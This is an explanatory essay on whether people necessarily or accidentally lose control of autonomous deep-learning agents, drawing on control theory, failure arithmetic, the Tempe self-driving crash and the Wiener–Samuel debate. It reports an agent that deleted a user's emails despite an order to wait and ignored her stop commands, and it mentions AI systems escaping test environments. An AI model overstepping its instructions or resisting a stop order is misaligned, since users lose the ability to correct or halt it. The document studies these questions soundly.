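# Whether loss of human control over autonomous deep-learning systems is necessary or accidental

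## What it means to control a deep-learning system

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system they have built or put to use. Researchers, AI companies and governments discuss it mainly in connection with deep-learning systems, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training rather than from rules written by hand. Most of the concern is about agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. People may lose control of an agent through an avoidable failure, or because of what the agent is, in which case better engineering of the same kind of system would not help.

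A small case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two has happened. Summer Yue, director of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her much bigger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails, and Yue's orders to stop had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post on X that Fortune (2026) reported on; she had to run to her computer to end the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. It also includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost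 the instruction during "context compaction", a step that condenses earlier text to make room for more.

Much of this looks like an ordinary fault. Engineers could store the approval rule where compaction cannot affect it, and they could supply a stop button that works from a phone. But the agent received the rule as a sentence, and a sentence fed into a trained network influences the output without guaranteeing it. If such systems work that way, each repair may only change where the next failure occurs. Whether people lose control of autonomous deep-learning systems by accident or by necessity depends on how these systems come to behave as they do, and on what it would mean to control them.

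### Training

A deep-learning system is a large mathematical function. Text, images or sound go in as numbers, pass through many layers of simple arithmetic, and come out as other numbers. The result depends on the weights, of which a large model has billions. Engineers start with weights that are more or less random and let a training procedure change them. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the output that the engineers want, and expresses the difference as one number, the loss. It then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

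new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with the weight)

The procedure is easy to follow in a network with a single weight w. The output is w times the input, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the loss (the squared error) is 16. The loss changes with w at a rate of −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step brings w to 2.28, and after ten steps it is about 2.99. The programmer chose the example, the measure of error and the step size, but did not set the final weight directly.

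Here anyone can see that the system has learned to multiply by three. With billions of weights, the same procedure produces a result that researchers can decipher in part, but they cannot simply read off what the system will do in a new situation. Developers of language models first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when human raters or an automatic checker score them highly. This training gives developers a great deal of influence over the model's behaviour, but they exert it through data and scores, and no line in the program specifies what the finished model should do with Yue's inbox.

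In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus (2019) traces the unease about such machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener considered a game-playing program that learns to beat its own designer. The legal moves must be knowable, an unambiguous criterion must rank them, and the program must be able to adjust its moves to score higher. The designer need not know a winning strategy. Elkus observes that even with ordinary programs there is a gap between what people can specify beforehand and what the program does when it runs. Training widens that gap because the designer specifies the score rather than the moves.

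### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program that acts on its output. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox or running code. The model returns text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The program carries out that action, adds the result to a running record, and sends the whole record back to the model, which returns the next action. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or somebody interrupts.

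A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad sentence, but an agent may delete a message by mistake. Because the agent runs its model repeatedly, the deletion then enters the record from which the model works out its next step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so on long tasks the surrounding program shortens the record, and whatever it omits no longer affects the model's output. If Yue's explanation is right, the order to wait was lost this way because a large inbox had made the record too long. SmarterArticles reports that the agent, when asked whether it remembered the order, answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That answer is poor evidence that the order had stayed in the record, because the question had just restated the order.

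An agent consists of a trained model, whose behaviour nobody programmed, and code that determines what the model's output can do. Programmers can write this code to block every deletion that a human has not approved, whatever text the model produces. Much of the disagreement about control is about how well such restrictions will work as agents become more capable and their tasks become harder to confine.

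### Setting and achieving goals

Writers on the loss of control seldom define control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Under the paper's definition, someone is in control if they can set goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are plausibly achievable and would not come about anyway. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control winning, because no honest player can win reliably. Travelling faster than light is not a plausible goal, because physics rules it out. The definition leaves open how plausible a goal must be and how reliably it must be achieved, and both depend on the setting.

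Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity may be a person, a company or a loose community such as the field of mathematics. They also allow an AI system to count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without assuming that it is conscious. Their definition of control has four requirements.

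The entity must be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. Someone who cannot find a job, for example, may send more applications, or give up that goal and retire early. An entity that cannot change its goal has lost some control even if it still achieves that goal.

Control also needs a working loop, in which a system senses the relevant part of the world, decides what to do, acts, and senses again. A thermostat does this with a thermometer, a rule and a heater, and a company does it with reports, meetings and orders.

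The system also needs enough capacity to handle the conditions it meets, which Chin and colleagues, following the cybernetician Ross Ashby, call requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a strong heater whose thermometer takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. For example, a powerful heater set never to exceed half power will deliver only half power, even in a blizzard.

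The last requirement is that the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Two goals count as aligned if acting on one helps achieve the other, misaligned if acting on one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant if neither happens. For example, a delivery company needs its drivers to aim to arrive on time, but a driver's goal of learning the guitar on free evenings is irrelevant to the company's goals.

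The inbox case met some of these requirements but not all. Yue could set a goal and change it, as she did when she ordered the agent to stop. She could also see that emails were disappearing and decide what to do about it. But she could not intervene effectively, because the messages she sent from her phone changed nothing. Speed made matters worse, because the agent could delete emails faster than she could cross a room, which left her with too little variety of response in the time available. The agent's working goal of clearing the inbox also differed from Yue's goal of clearing it with her approval. Better alignment would have made the stop command unnecessary, but even without it, a more effective stop command would have limited the harm.

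These requirements can conflict. Chin and colleagues point out that rules that keep a subordinate aligned usually also limit what it can do, so the most capable helper is often not the most closely aligned one. An agent that asks before every deletion is safer than one that does not, but it saves its user less time. They also hold that nobody ever has absolute control over machines or anything else, because no control loop is free of faults and no system can counter every possible disturbance. Showing that control over AI would be less than certain is therefore a weak argument against it, since control over human workers such as lorry drivers is also less than certain.

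### Levels of control and different controllers

Because control concerns goals, a person may have it for one goal and lack it for another. Chin and colleagues express this as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if system s can reliably achieve goal g. An entity is in control of g if it has some system available for which the answer is yes. The answer may well be no for a smaller goal that serves g. The delivery company does not decide how a driver takes a bend, but it can still get the parcels delivered. If a road closes, the plan for that lorry fails, but the company keeps control of delivery by sending the goods another way. Similarly, when an agent escapes its user's control for ten minutes, the user loses control at a low level, and the loss may or may not spread to higher levels.

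Control also has to be defined in terms of who holds it. Elkus points out that the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, is told from the standpoint of the person who made the spell, and that the story changes when an ordinary user is at its centre. In his example, a fictional teenager, Jessica, has lost control of her old laptop to strangers, who use it to record her. The possible controllers of an agent include at least the company that trained the model, the programmers who wrote the surrounding software, the user who set the task, and possibly an intruder. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer as the controller and defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That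 is a reasonable choice for judging the most serious risks, but it excludes someone in Yue's position, so findings about "loss of control" in one work may not carry over to another.

### Four responses to one order

Even when it is clear who the controller is, people may want different things from a machine that obeys them. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds.

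| Kind of control | What the car does | What its behaviour depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The words, read with common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls over at the next rest stop, since the passenger probably needs a toilet | A model of what the passenger intends |
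| Delegated | Stops at a gym before anyone has spoken, since a workout would do the passenger good | A judgement of what is best for the passenger |

Yampolskiy sees the list as a tradeoff between control and safety. Literal obedience is dangerous because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious, while a car that decides everything may be safe but leaves nobody else in charge. In Yampolskiy's view, people can't have both control and safety, whether they keep control or the AI has it. Uuk and colleagues adopt the scheme, rename aligned control "intention-based", and count only failures of implicit and intention-based control as loss of control. They exclude explicit control partly because literal obedience fails for an order such as "Disobey me".

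If control means setting and achieving goals, the trade-off is less strict than it looks. A passenger who needs a toilet gets what they want from the aligned car, while the explicit car leaves them standing in traffic. In that respect, interpreting the order more loosely gives the passenger more control. The passenger also needs to be able to correct the car's wrong guesses. If they say that they feel ill and want to get out now, and the car changes course, they remain in control even though the car interprets nearly everything they say. The passenger loses control in the delegated car, where they set no goal at all.

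The gym example also shows why alignment and control are separate matters. A car that acts for its passenger's health could be called well aligned even if it ignores everything the passenger asks. Uuk and colleagues avoid this confusion by tying alignment to the objectives that a party actually intends. On their account, alignment in this strict sense is enough for control, because a system that robustly pursued its developers' intentions would stay controllable, but it is not necessary, because sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control.

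Yampolskiy's wider conclusion, that people cannot fully control advanced AI, concerns a much harder case than a car. He chooses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and requires complete safety because he holds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. All of today's agents fall between these two cases.

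### Controllability in control theory

Engineers have an exact meaning for "controllable". In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, a system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the one to the other in finite time. Consider a system whose state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and which has one input, u. At each step x₁ stays as it is, and x₂ changes by the input:

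x₁(next) = x₁
x₂(next) = x₂ + u

From the state (0, 0), an operator can reach (0, 5) at once by setting u to 5. But no choice of u will reach (3, 5), because u does not affect x₁, so the system is uncontrollable by the definition.

The general test for such systems uses two arrays of numbers. A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes where the input enters. Over two steps, the inputs can push the state only along B and AB, where AB is the result of applying one step of the system to a push along B. If those two directions differ, the operator can combine them to reach any point in the plane. Here B is (0, 1), and since A leaves everything unchanged, AB is also (0, 1). The operator can therefore move the state along only one of the plane's two dimensions.

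Adding a second input, v, that acts on x₁ solves the problem, because the operator can then reach any target in one step. Another solution is to keep the single input u and link the variables, so that x₁ grows at each step by the current value of x₂. AB is then (1, 1), which differs from B, and u is enough. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the operator sets u to 3 and then to −3. The first input raises x₂ to 3. In the next step, x₂ raises x₁ to 3 while the second input returns x₂ to zero. The operator steers x₁ indirectly, much as a company steers its drivers through bonuses and schedules.

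Control theorists therefore treat controllability as a property of A and B together. Whether a system is controllable depends on the means available for acting on it. Yue could not control the agent from the phone but could control the same agent from the computer. The basic test for controllability places no bound on the size of the inputs, and it requires only that a suitable sequence of inputs exist, not that anybody be able to find it or that the system stay where the operator has put it. The theory also assumes known equations, which nobody has for an agent operating in a mailbox, so the example does not settle whether people can control agents. It does show that to prove a system uncontrollable in principle, one would have to rule out every means of control that anyone could ever use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, makes the same point about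 the claim that a friendly AI is impossible. That claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

### What exactly is lost

A system is uncontrolled if nobody is currently directing or correcting it, and uncontrollable for a given controller if that controller couldn't do so with the means at hand. A parked car that starts rolling downhill with nobody inside is uncontrolled, but anyone who can reach its working brake can stop it. A system can also do what people want while being uncontrollable, which is harder to notice. Yue's agent did what she wanted during the weeks with the test inbox, when nobody needed the stop command from the phone, but the command was probably no more effective then than it was later. Good behaviour over a long period is evidence that a system is doing what people want, but much weaker evidence that they could make it stop.

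The other distinction is between losing control of a machine and losing control of what people care about. Under most definitions, control is lost when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system or when the system operates outside human control. Chin and colleagues think this is too narrow. People might command every one of their machines and still not get what they want from them. They can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, courts flooded with fabricated evidence and journals flooded with fabricated papers may become unable to do their work, even if every program involved did exactly what its user asked. Conversely, losing control of a machine need not mean losing much else, provided that people can switch to another way of reaching their goal.

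The broad definition covers both a misleading chatbot and the end of human self-government, so it doesn't help distinguish which losses of control to fear. As Chin and colleagues acknowledge, it also implies that people have been losing control in varying degrees for a long time, to systems far less capable than any superintelligence. The narrower definition suits the question of whether an agent must escape its operators, but the broader one is needed to account for the possibility that people hand over one decision after another to machines that never disobey.

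### The objection that control was never held

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2021) rejects the premise of the question, arguing that people cannot lose control they never had. He opposes what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design, and compares technological development to evolution. Programmers introduce variations, but their tools and existing code shape the product more than their decisions do, and users and markets determine which products survive. Lee illustrates this with the French philosopher Alain's description of fishing boats in Brittany. Each boat is a copy of another, and the sea selects among them by sinking the bad ones, which nobody then copies.

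Lee also asks who "we" are. Nearly eight billion people do not jointly control anything, and learning that investors or politicians do would be little comfort. He doubts that "control" here resembles steering a car, because every turn of the wheel redraws the map. He thinks people can still nudge the process through incentives, penalties and education, and adds that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker.

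If nudges reliably bring the supertanker to the port its crew has chosen, the crew controls the ship in the sense of setting and achieving goals. Chin and colleagues reply similarly to a related view in sociology, which holds that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. They argue that the methods its defenders recommend in place of control are very close to control itself. Lee's argument counts against a demanding notion of control as complete design from above, which few people need to claim.

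Lee's argument is also about the course of technology as a whole, and it does not transfer easily to single machines. A user who can stop an agent on Monday but not on Tuesday has lost some control over it, whoever or whatever shaped the development of agents. Lee's case is strong on the larger scale, because nobody has shown that humanity, or any government, was steering the development of AI to begin with. If nobody was, then people never had some of the control they say they are about to lose, and the question is whether they can gain it.

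## Accidental and principled loss of control

When a car's brake hose bursts on a hill, the driver loses control of the car, and a new hose restores it. This loss is accidental because it comes from a fault that someone can fix without changing the kind of system. Once an artillery shell has left the barrel, the gunner cannot redirect it, and a better-made shell would only land closer to the original target. Fins and a radio receiver would let the gunner steer the shell, but they would turn it into a guided missile. The gunner's loss of control is principled because it follows from the kind of system, and no improvement that keeps the system the same kind would remove it.

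A loss of control is accidental if it would disappear once someone repaired the fault without changing the kind of system involved, and principled if it would remain.

By the test, the loss of control in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice is accidental, although writers on AI often use the fable as an example of principled loss. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), for example, applies it to the AI systems that broke out of their test environments that year. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice chops the water-carrying broom in half when it will not stop, and the two halves flood the house twice as fast. The master then comes home and stops the broom with a few words, so the apprentice needed only a spell that he could have learned.

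### What counts as the same kind

The result of the test depends on what "the same kind" means. Suppose the agent in Summer Yue's inbox had a tendency in its weights to continue a task after being told to stop. If the kind is "this model", with exactly these weights, the loss of control is principled, because engineers cannot remove the tendency without changing the weights and so making a different model. If the kind is "trained networks", engineers can retrain the network, so the loss is accidental unless every network trained this way ends up with the tendency. If the kind is "any autonomous agent", it includes programs with handwritten rules and perhaps people too. In that case, a single agent of any design that reliably stops on command would show that the loss does not follow from autonomy.

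The more narrowly a kind of system is described, the easier it is to show that losing control of it is principled, and the less the result matters. Pressing the pedal can't stop any car with a burst brake hose, but drivers can avoid such cars. A proof that people must lose control of every autonomous agent would matter a great deal, but it would be far harder to give. The claims most worth arguing about concern kinds of system that are narrow enough for the claim to be plausible and useful enough that people would give something up by avoiding them.

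For the test to be fair, both sides must also agree on what kind of system they are judging before they look at what went wrong. Otherwise, a critic can include the fault in the description, which makes the failure look inevitable, and a defender can describe the system so broadly that every failure looks like bad luck.

### Four meanings of "must"

Someone who writes that people must lose control of AI may mean any of four things, and each needs a different sort of evidence.

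The claim that humans necessarily lose control of autonomous systems may be true by definition. If "autonomous" means "not under anyone else's control", then nobody can control an autonomous system, just as nobody can be married to a bachelor, and no experiment could overturn the claim. But we can't apply it to a particular machine until someone has shown that the machine is autonomous in that sense.

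Principled loss of control may be mathematically provable. In the control-theory example, no operator, however clever, could change x₁ through the input u. Such a theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, so the dispute is then about whether real agents meet them and whether the theorem rules out something that people need.

Loss of control may be unavoidable for systems built in a particular way. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes a network that had learned to sort images into "cars" and "not cars". Researchers changed a few pixels in pictures of cars, too slightly for people to notice, and the network classified the altered pictures as "not cars". Engineers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler fears this may be like flattening a lump under a carpet, which then appears somewhere else. If every network trained on examples has such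 weak spots, those weak spots are principled for systems built that way.

Such a claim rests on experience with existing designs, so it can become outdated. Wheeler also reported that no single network could learn dozens of Atari games, because training on one game disrupted what the network had learned from the others. Within a few years, single networks were playing dozens of them.

Finally, a loss of control may be nearly certain over many actions because each one carries a small risk, even if no particular failure had to happen.

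### Small risks over many actions

Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each action, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single action goes well is 0.9999. The chance that n actions all go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

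If each action has an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over 100 actions, 9.5 percent over 1,000, 63 percent over 10,000, and over 99 percent over 50,000. An agent that acts 100 times an hour completes 10,000 actions in just over four days, and a thousand copies together complete them in six minutes. To reduce the chance of any failure in 10,000 actions to 1 percent, engineers would have to reduce the risk per action to about one in a million.

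The arithmetic is about failures, which do not always lead to a loss of control. If a user notices and reverses 99 out of every 100 failures, the risk of an unnoticed one is again one in a million per action. A loss of control can also be nearly certain without being necessary in principle. In a country with millions of cars, some brake hose will almost certainly burst this year, but a mechanic can repair each one.

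Real failures are often correlated. Suppose the 10,000 actions come in 100 batches of 100, and each batch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that ruins all its actions. The average number of failed actions stays the same, but the chance of any failure falls from 63 percent to 1 percent because failures now come a hundred at a time. Copies of one model share weights, so a defect in those weights could affect all the copies at once.

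Correlation also weakens backups. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail only once in 10,000 times, but if the same cause disables both, they fail together once in 100. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber ring in case the first failed. When the first ring failed, it led the second to fail too. The backup had also helped convince managers that it was safe to launch in cold weather.

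Repairs change the result in the other direction, because the formula holds only while the risk stays the same. Suppose that engineers halve the risk after every 10,000 actions. The expected number of failures is 1 in the first 10,000 actions, 1/2 in the next 10,000, then 1/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds 2. Even if the agent runs forever, the chance of at least one failure is then only about 86 percent. But if repairs reduce the risk more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original level, the total grows without limit and a failure is again certain eventually. Whether many small risks make a failure inevitable therefore depends on how quickly people learn from failures, and on whether they survive the early ones.

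A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A system with a 3 in 10,000 risk of failure per action still has a 5 percent chance of completing 10,000 actions without a failure.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

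| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detected an unknown object, which the software expected to stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
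| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator in the driver's seat took the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

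Uber had deliberately restricted emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the investigators' preliminary report (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2018). When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator stepped in, but it did not alert the operator. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and because the car's brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

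According to the preliminary report, which KQED also quoted, the self-driving system was operating normally and had recorded no faults. Yet by the test, the loss of control was accidental. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. The car was still self-driving after these changes. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it is strong evidence that the crash did not follow from the car's autonomy. A loss of control can be accidental even when every part works as designed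 and the people in charge chose the settings.

Wheeler sees a broader dilemma in the crash. A car that must consult a person before classifying anything or acting is not really driving itself, but a car that can do these things alone exposes people to its mistakes. Wheeler thinks people can be comfortable handing over control only if such mistakes are rare cases that engineers can eliminate, and doubts that they are.

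Even if trained classifiers will always make some mistakes, those mistakes need not cause fatal crashes. A car can brake for an object in its lane without identifying it. But a car that brakes for everything will often brake when there is no danger, which is what Uber was trying to avoid. Making any imperfect detector more sensitive means it misses fewer real dangers but produces more false alarms. Better sensors and software reduce both kinds of error without eliminating either.

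The remaining safeguard was the operator, who could have braked or steered. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34 percent of the time the car had been moving on public roads. The NTSB attributed this to automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If the risk of a fatal crash had been 1 in 50,000 per trip, the chance of at least one in that many trips would have been 63 percent. After a long series of uneventful trips, operators would therefore have had little reason to stay alert, and engineers would have had little evidence that the risk was acceptable.

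### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, engineers can repair every fault they find and still not prevent the next accident. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which partly destroyed a reactor core. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he contrasted "discrete" accidents, in which a part or a person fails and someone corrects the problem, with "normal" accidents, which arise from the system itself. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, called the accident discrete because a relief valve had failed and the operators had then followed the wrong procedure. Perrow replied that several pieces of equipment had failed, that the design contained a major error, and that the operators had done what some experts had earlier recommended.

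Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. When a system has both properties, small failures combine into an accident far worse than any of them would have caused alone.

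Part of Perrow's evidence seems to count against his argument. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling because pressure was rising in one part of the system, although it was falling in the core. The same mistake later worsened the accident at Three Mile Island. After the Davis-Besse incident, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo recommending that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo circulated internally for more than a year, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. If it had gone out earlier, the accident might have been much milder. Perrow answered that US plants were sending regulators about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and only hindsight showed which of them mattered.

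If Perrow is right, each accident has a cause that engineers could have removed, but in a complex enough system they will never find all such causes in time. The recurrence of accidents is then principled, even though each one is accidental. Perrow combined two of the four meanings of "must", since he held that accidents are unavoidable for a way of building systems and therefore nearly certain over many years of operation. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he asked whether societies should allow systems with enough potential for catastrophe to exist at all. That question makes sense if the loss is principled, because people can then avoid it only by abandoning that kind of system.

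Researchers who studied organisations with good safety records disagreed. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land planes under severe time pressure. They thought these operations took place under the most extreme conditions of any activity they had studied. Related studies of carriers and air traffic control credited their good records to technical expertise, close attention to small problems, constant learning, and willingness to let the people on the spot make decisions. If such organisations can run hazardous and complex systems for many years with few accidents, complexity alone does not make accidents inevitable.

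Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. Perrow's theory predicts high accident rates for nuclear weapons and aircraft, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial flying had become remarkably safe. Mining, which ranks fairly low on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling, has historically been very dangerous. They argue that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. The example therefore does not refute Perrow's claim about tightly coupled systems, but it shows that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system.

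Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's main error was to classify whole industries instead of designs. American nuclear plants resembled one another because the country had in effect required one basic design, and nuclear reactions do not require every plant to be equally complex. Perrow himself acknowledged that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory nearly true by definition. Leveson and colleagues still accept that greater complexity tends to cause more accidents, because designers cannot foresee every interaction, and that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient.

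A narrower version of Perrow's claim still holds despite this criticism. If a design really is complex and tightly coupled, and its builders will not accept the drawbacks of loosening the coupling, they should expect accidents that nobody foresaw. An agent that permanently deletes emails as soon as it decides to is more tightly coupled than one whose deletions take effect a day later, even if both run on the same trained model.

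### Machines that surprise their makers

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy blurs the distinction in another way, by claiming that some engineers want their creations to surprise them. These engineers would then have wanted something like loss of control from the start, so it would be neither a fault nor an unwanted consequence of the design. The loss might even count as principled if the machines are described as "built to surprise".

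People can want a machine to surprise them and still keep control of it. A programmer may hope that a chess program finds moves nobody has thought of, and can still switch it off, because the surprise is limited to how it wins. An engineer who wants a machine to surprise people about its goals, or about whether it will stop, is making a choice that other engineers can refuse to make. Dupuy's claim is a reason to watch what engineers want, but it does not show that the machines themselves make loss of control unavoidable.

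Norbert Wiener had already connected surprise with loss of control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always intervene. His example was a real checkers program that could beat its own designer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "completely effective control" by their makers. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later developed this idea for learning machines in general.

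Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but his main worry was that they may understand it only after it has done its work. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener imagined an apprentice who drowns before he finds the right spell in his master's books, and a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A limit on unsold stock would have saved the owner, so that loss of control is accidental. If we define the kind of machine as one that acts faster than anyone can check, in ways that nobody can undo, the loss is principled. Wiener warned that people who use such machines had better be sure of the purpose they put into them.

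Four months later, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In Samuel's view, a machine has no will, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules that the programmer supplied. Apart from the occasional malfunction, everything it produces comes from what people put in. This implies that people lose control only through malfunctions or their own mistakes, so every loss would be accidental.

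Samuel addressed where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's argument depended on whether people can correct that behaviour in time. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill causes everything that follows but still cannot stop it. Similarly, a programmer who supplies the examples and the learning rule has supplied everything that produces the trained weights, but does not know in advance what they will be.

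In other respects, the two men were closer than their exchange suggests. Asked in a 1964 U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener answered that the danger was real "if we don't take a realistic attitude", and he blamed intellectual laziness. The danger he described was therefore not a principled one, because people could avert it by thinking harder. Two decades after their dispute, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to people blaming computers for human failings. But he also wrote that computers had advanced far beyond what Wiener had expected in the early 1950s, and that these advances would have alarmed Wiener even more.

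Wiener does make a claim of principle in one sentence: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The example makes it plausible that a master will struggle to control a much cleverer servant. It does not show that intelligence and obedience are incompatible, and Wiener offered no argument that they are.

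## The argument that autonomy by definition excludes control

Unlike Wiener's claim about intelligence, the claim that autonomy excludes control comes with an argument. The argument needs no evidence about machines, because it rests on the meaning of "autonomous", which comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law":

1. An autonomous thing governs itself.
2. Whatever governs itself is not governed by anything else.
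3. Deep-learning agents are autonomous.
4. Therefore, nobody can control deep-learning agents.

The second premise is more than a play on words. To govern something is to have final say over what it does, and two parties cannot both have final say on the same matter. If the user can overrule the agent, the agent is acting only with the user's permission and does not govern itself. Better engineering could not change this. If the argument worked, every autonomous agent would necessarily involve a loss of control, whatever its design.

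Some opponents of such agents come close to this view. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats full autonomy as ceding full human control, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) warns that full autonomy without human oversight could have uncontrollable consequences. But both papers advise developers against a choice that is still open, so neither concludes that people have already lost control. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat the loss of control as a matter of degree. They conclude that autonomy reduces human control or oversight, since a driverless car, for example, must sometimes brake or swerve with no time to consult anyone.

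### What "autonomous" can mean

For machines, Wheeler takes governing to mean controlling, so an autonomous machine is one that controls itself or some relevant part of its activity. He mentions the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. When the engine runs too fast, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

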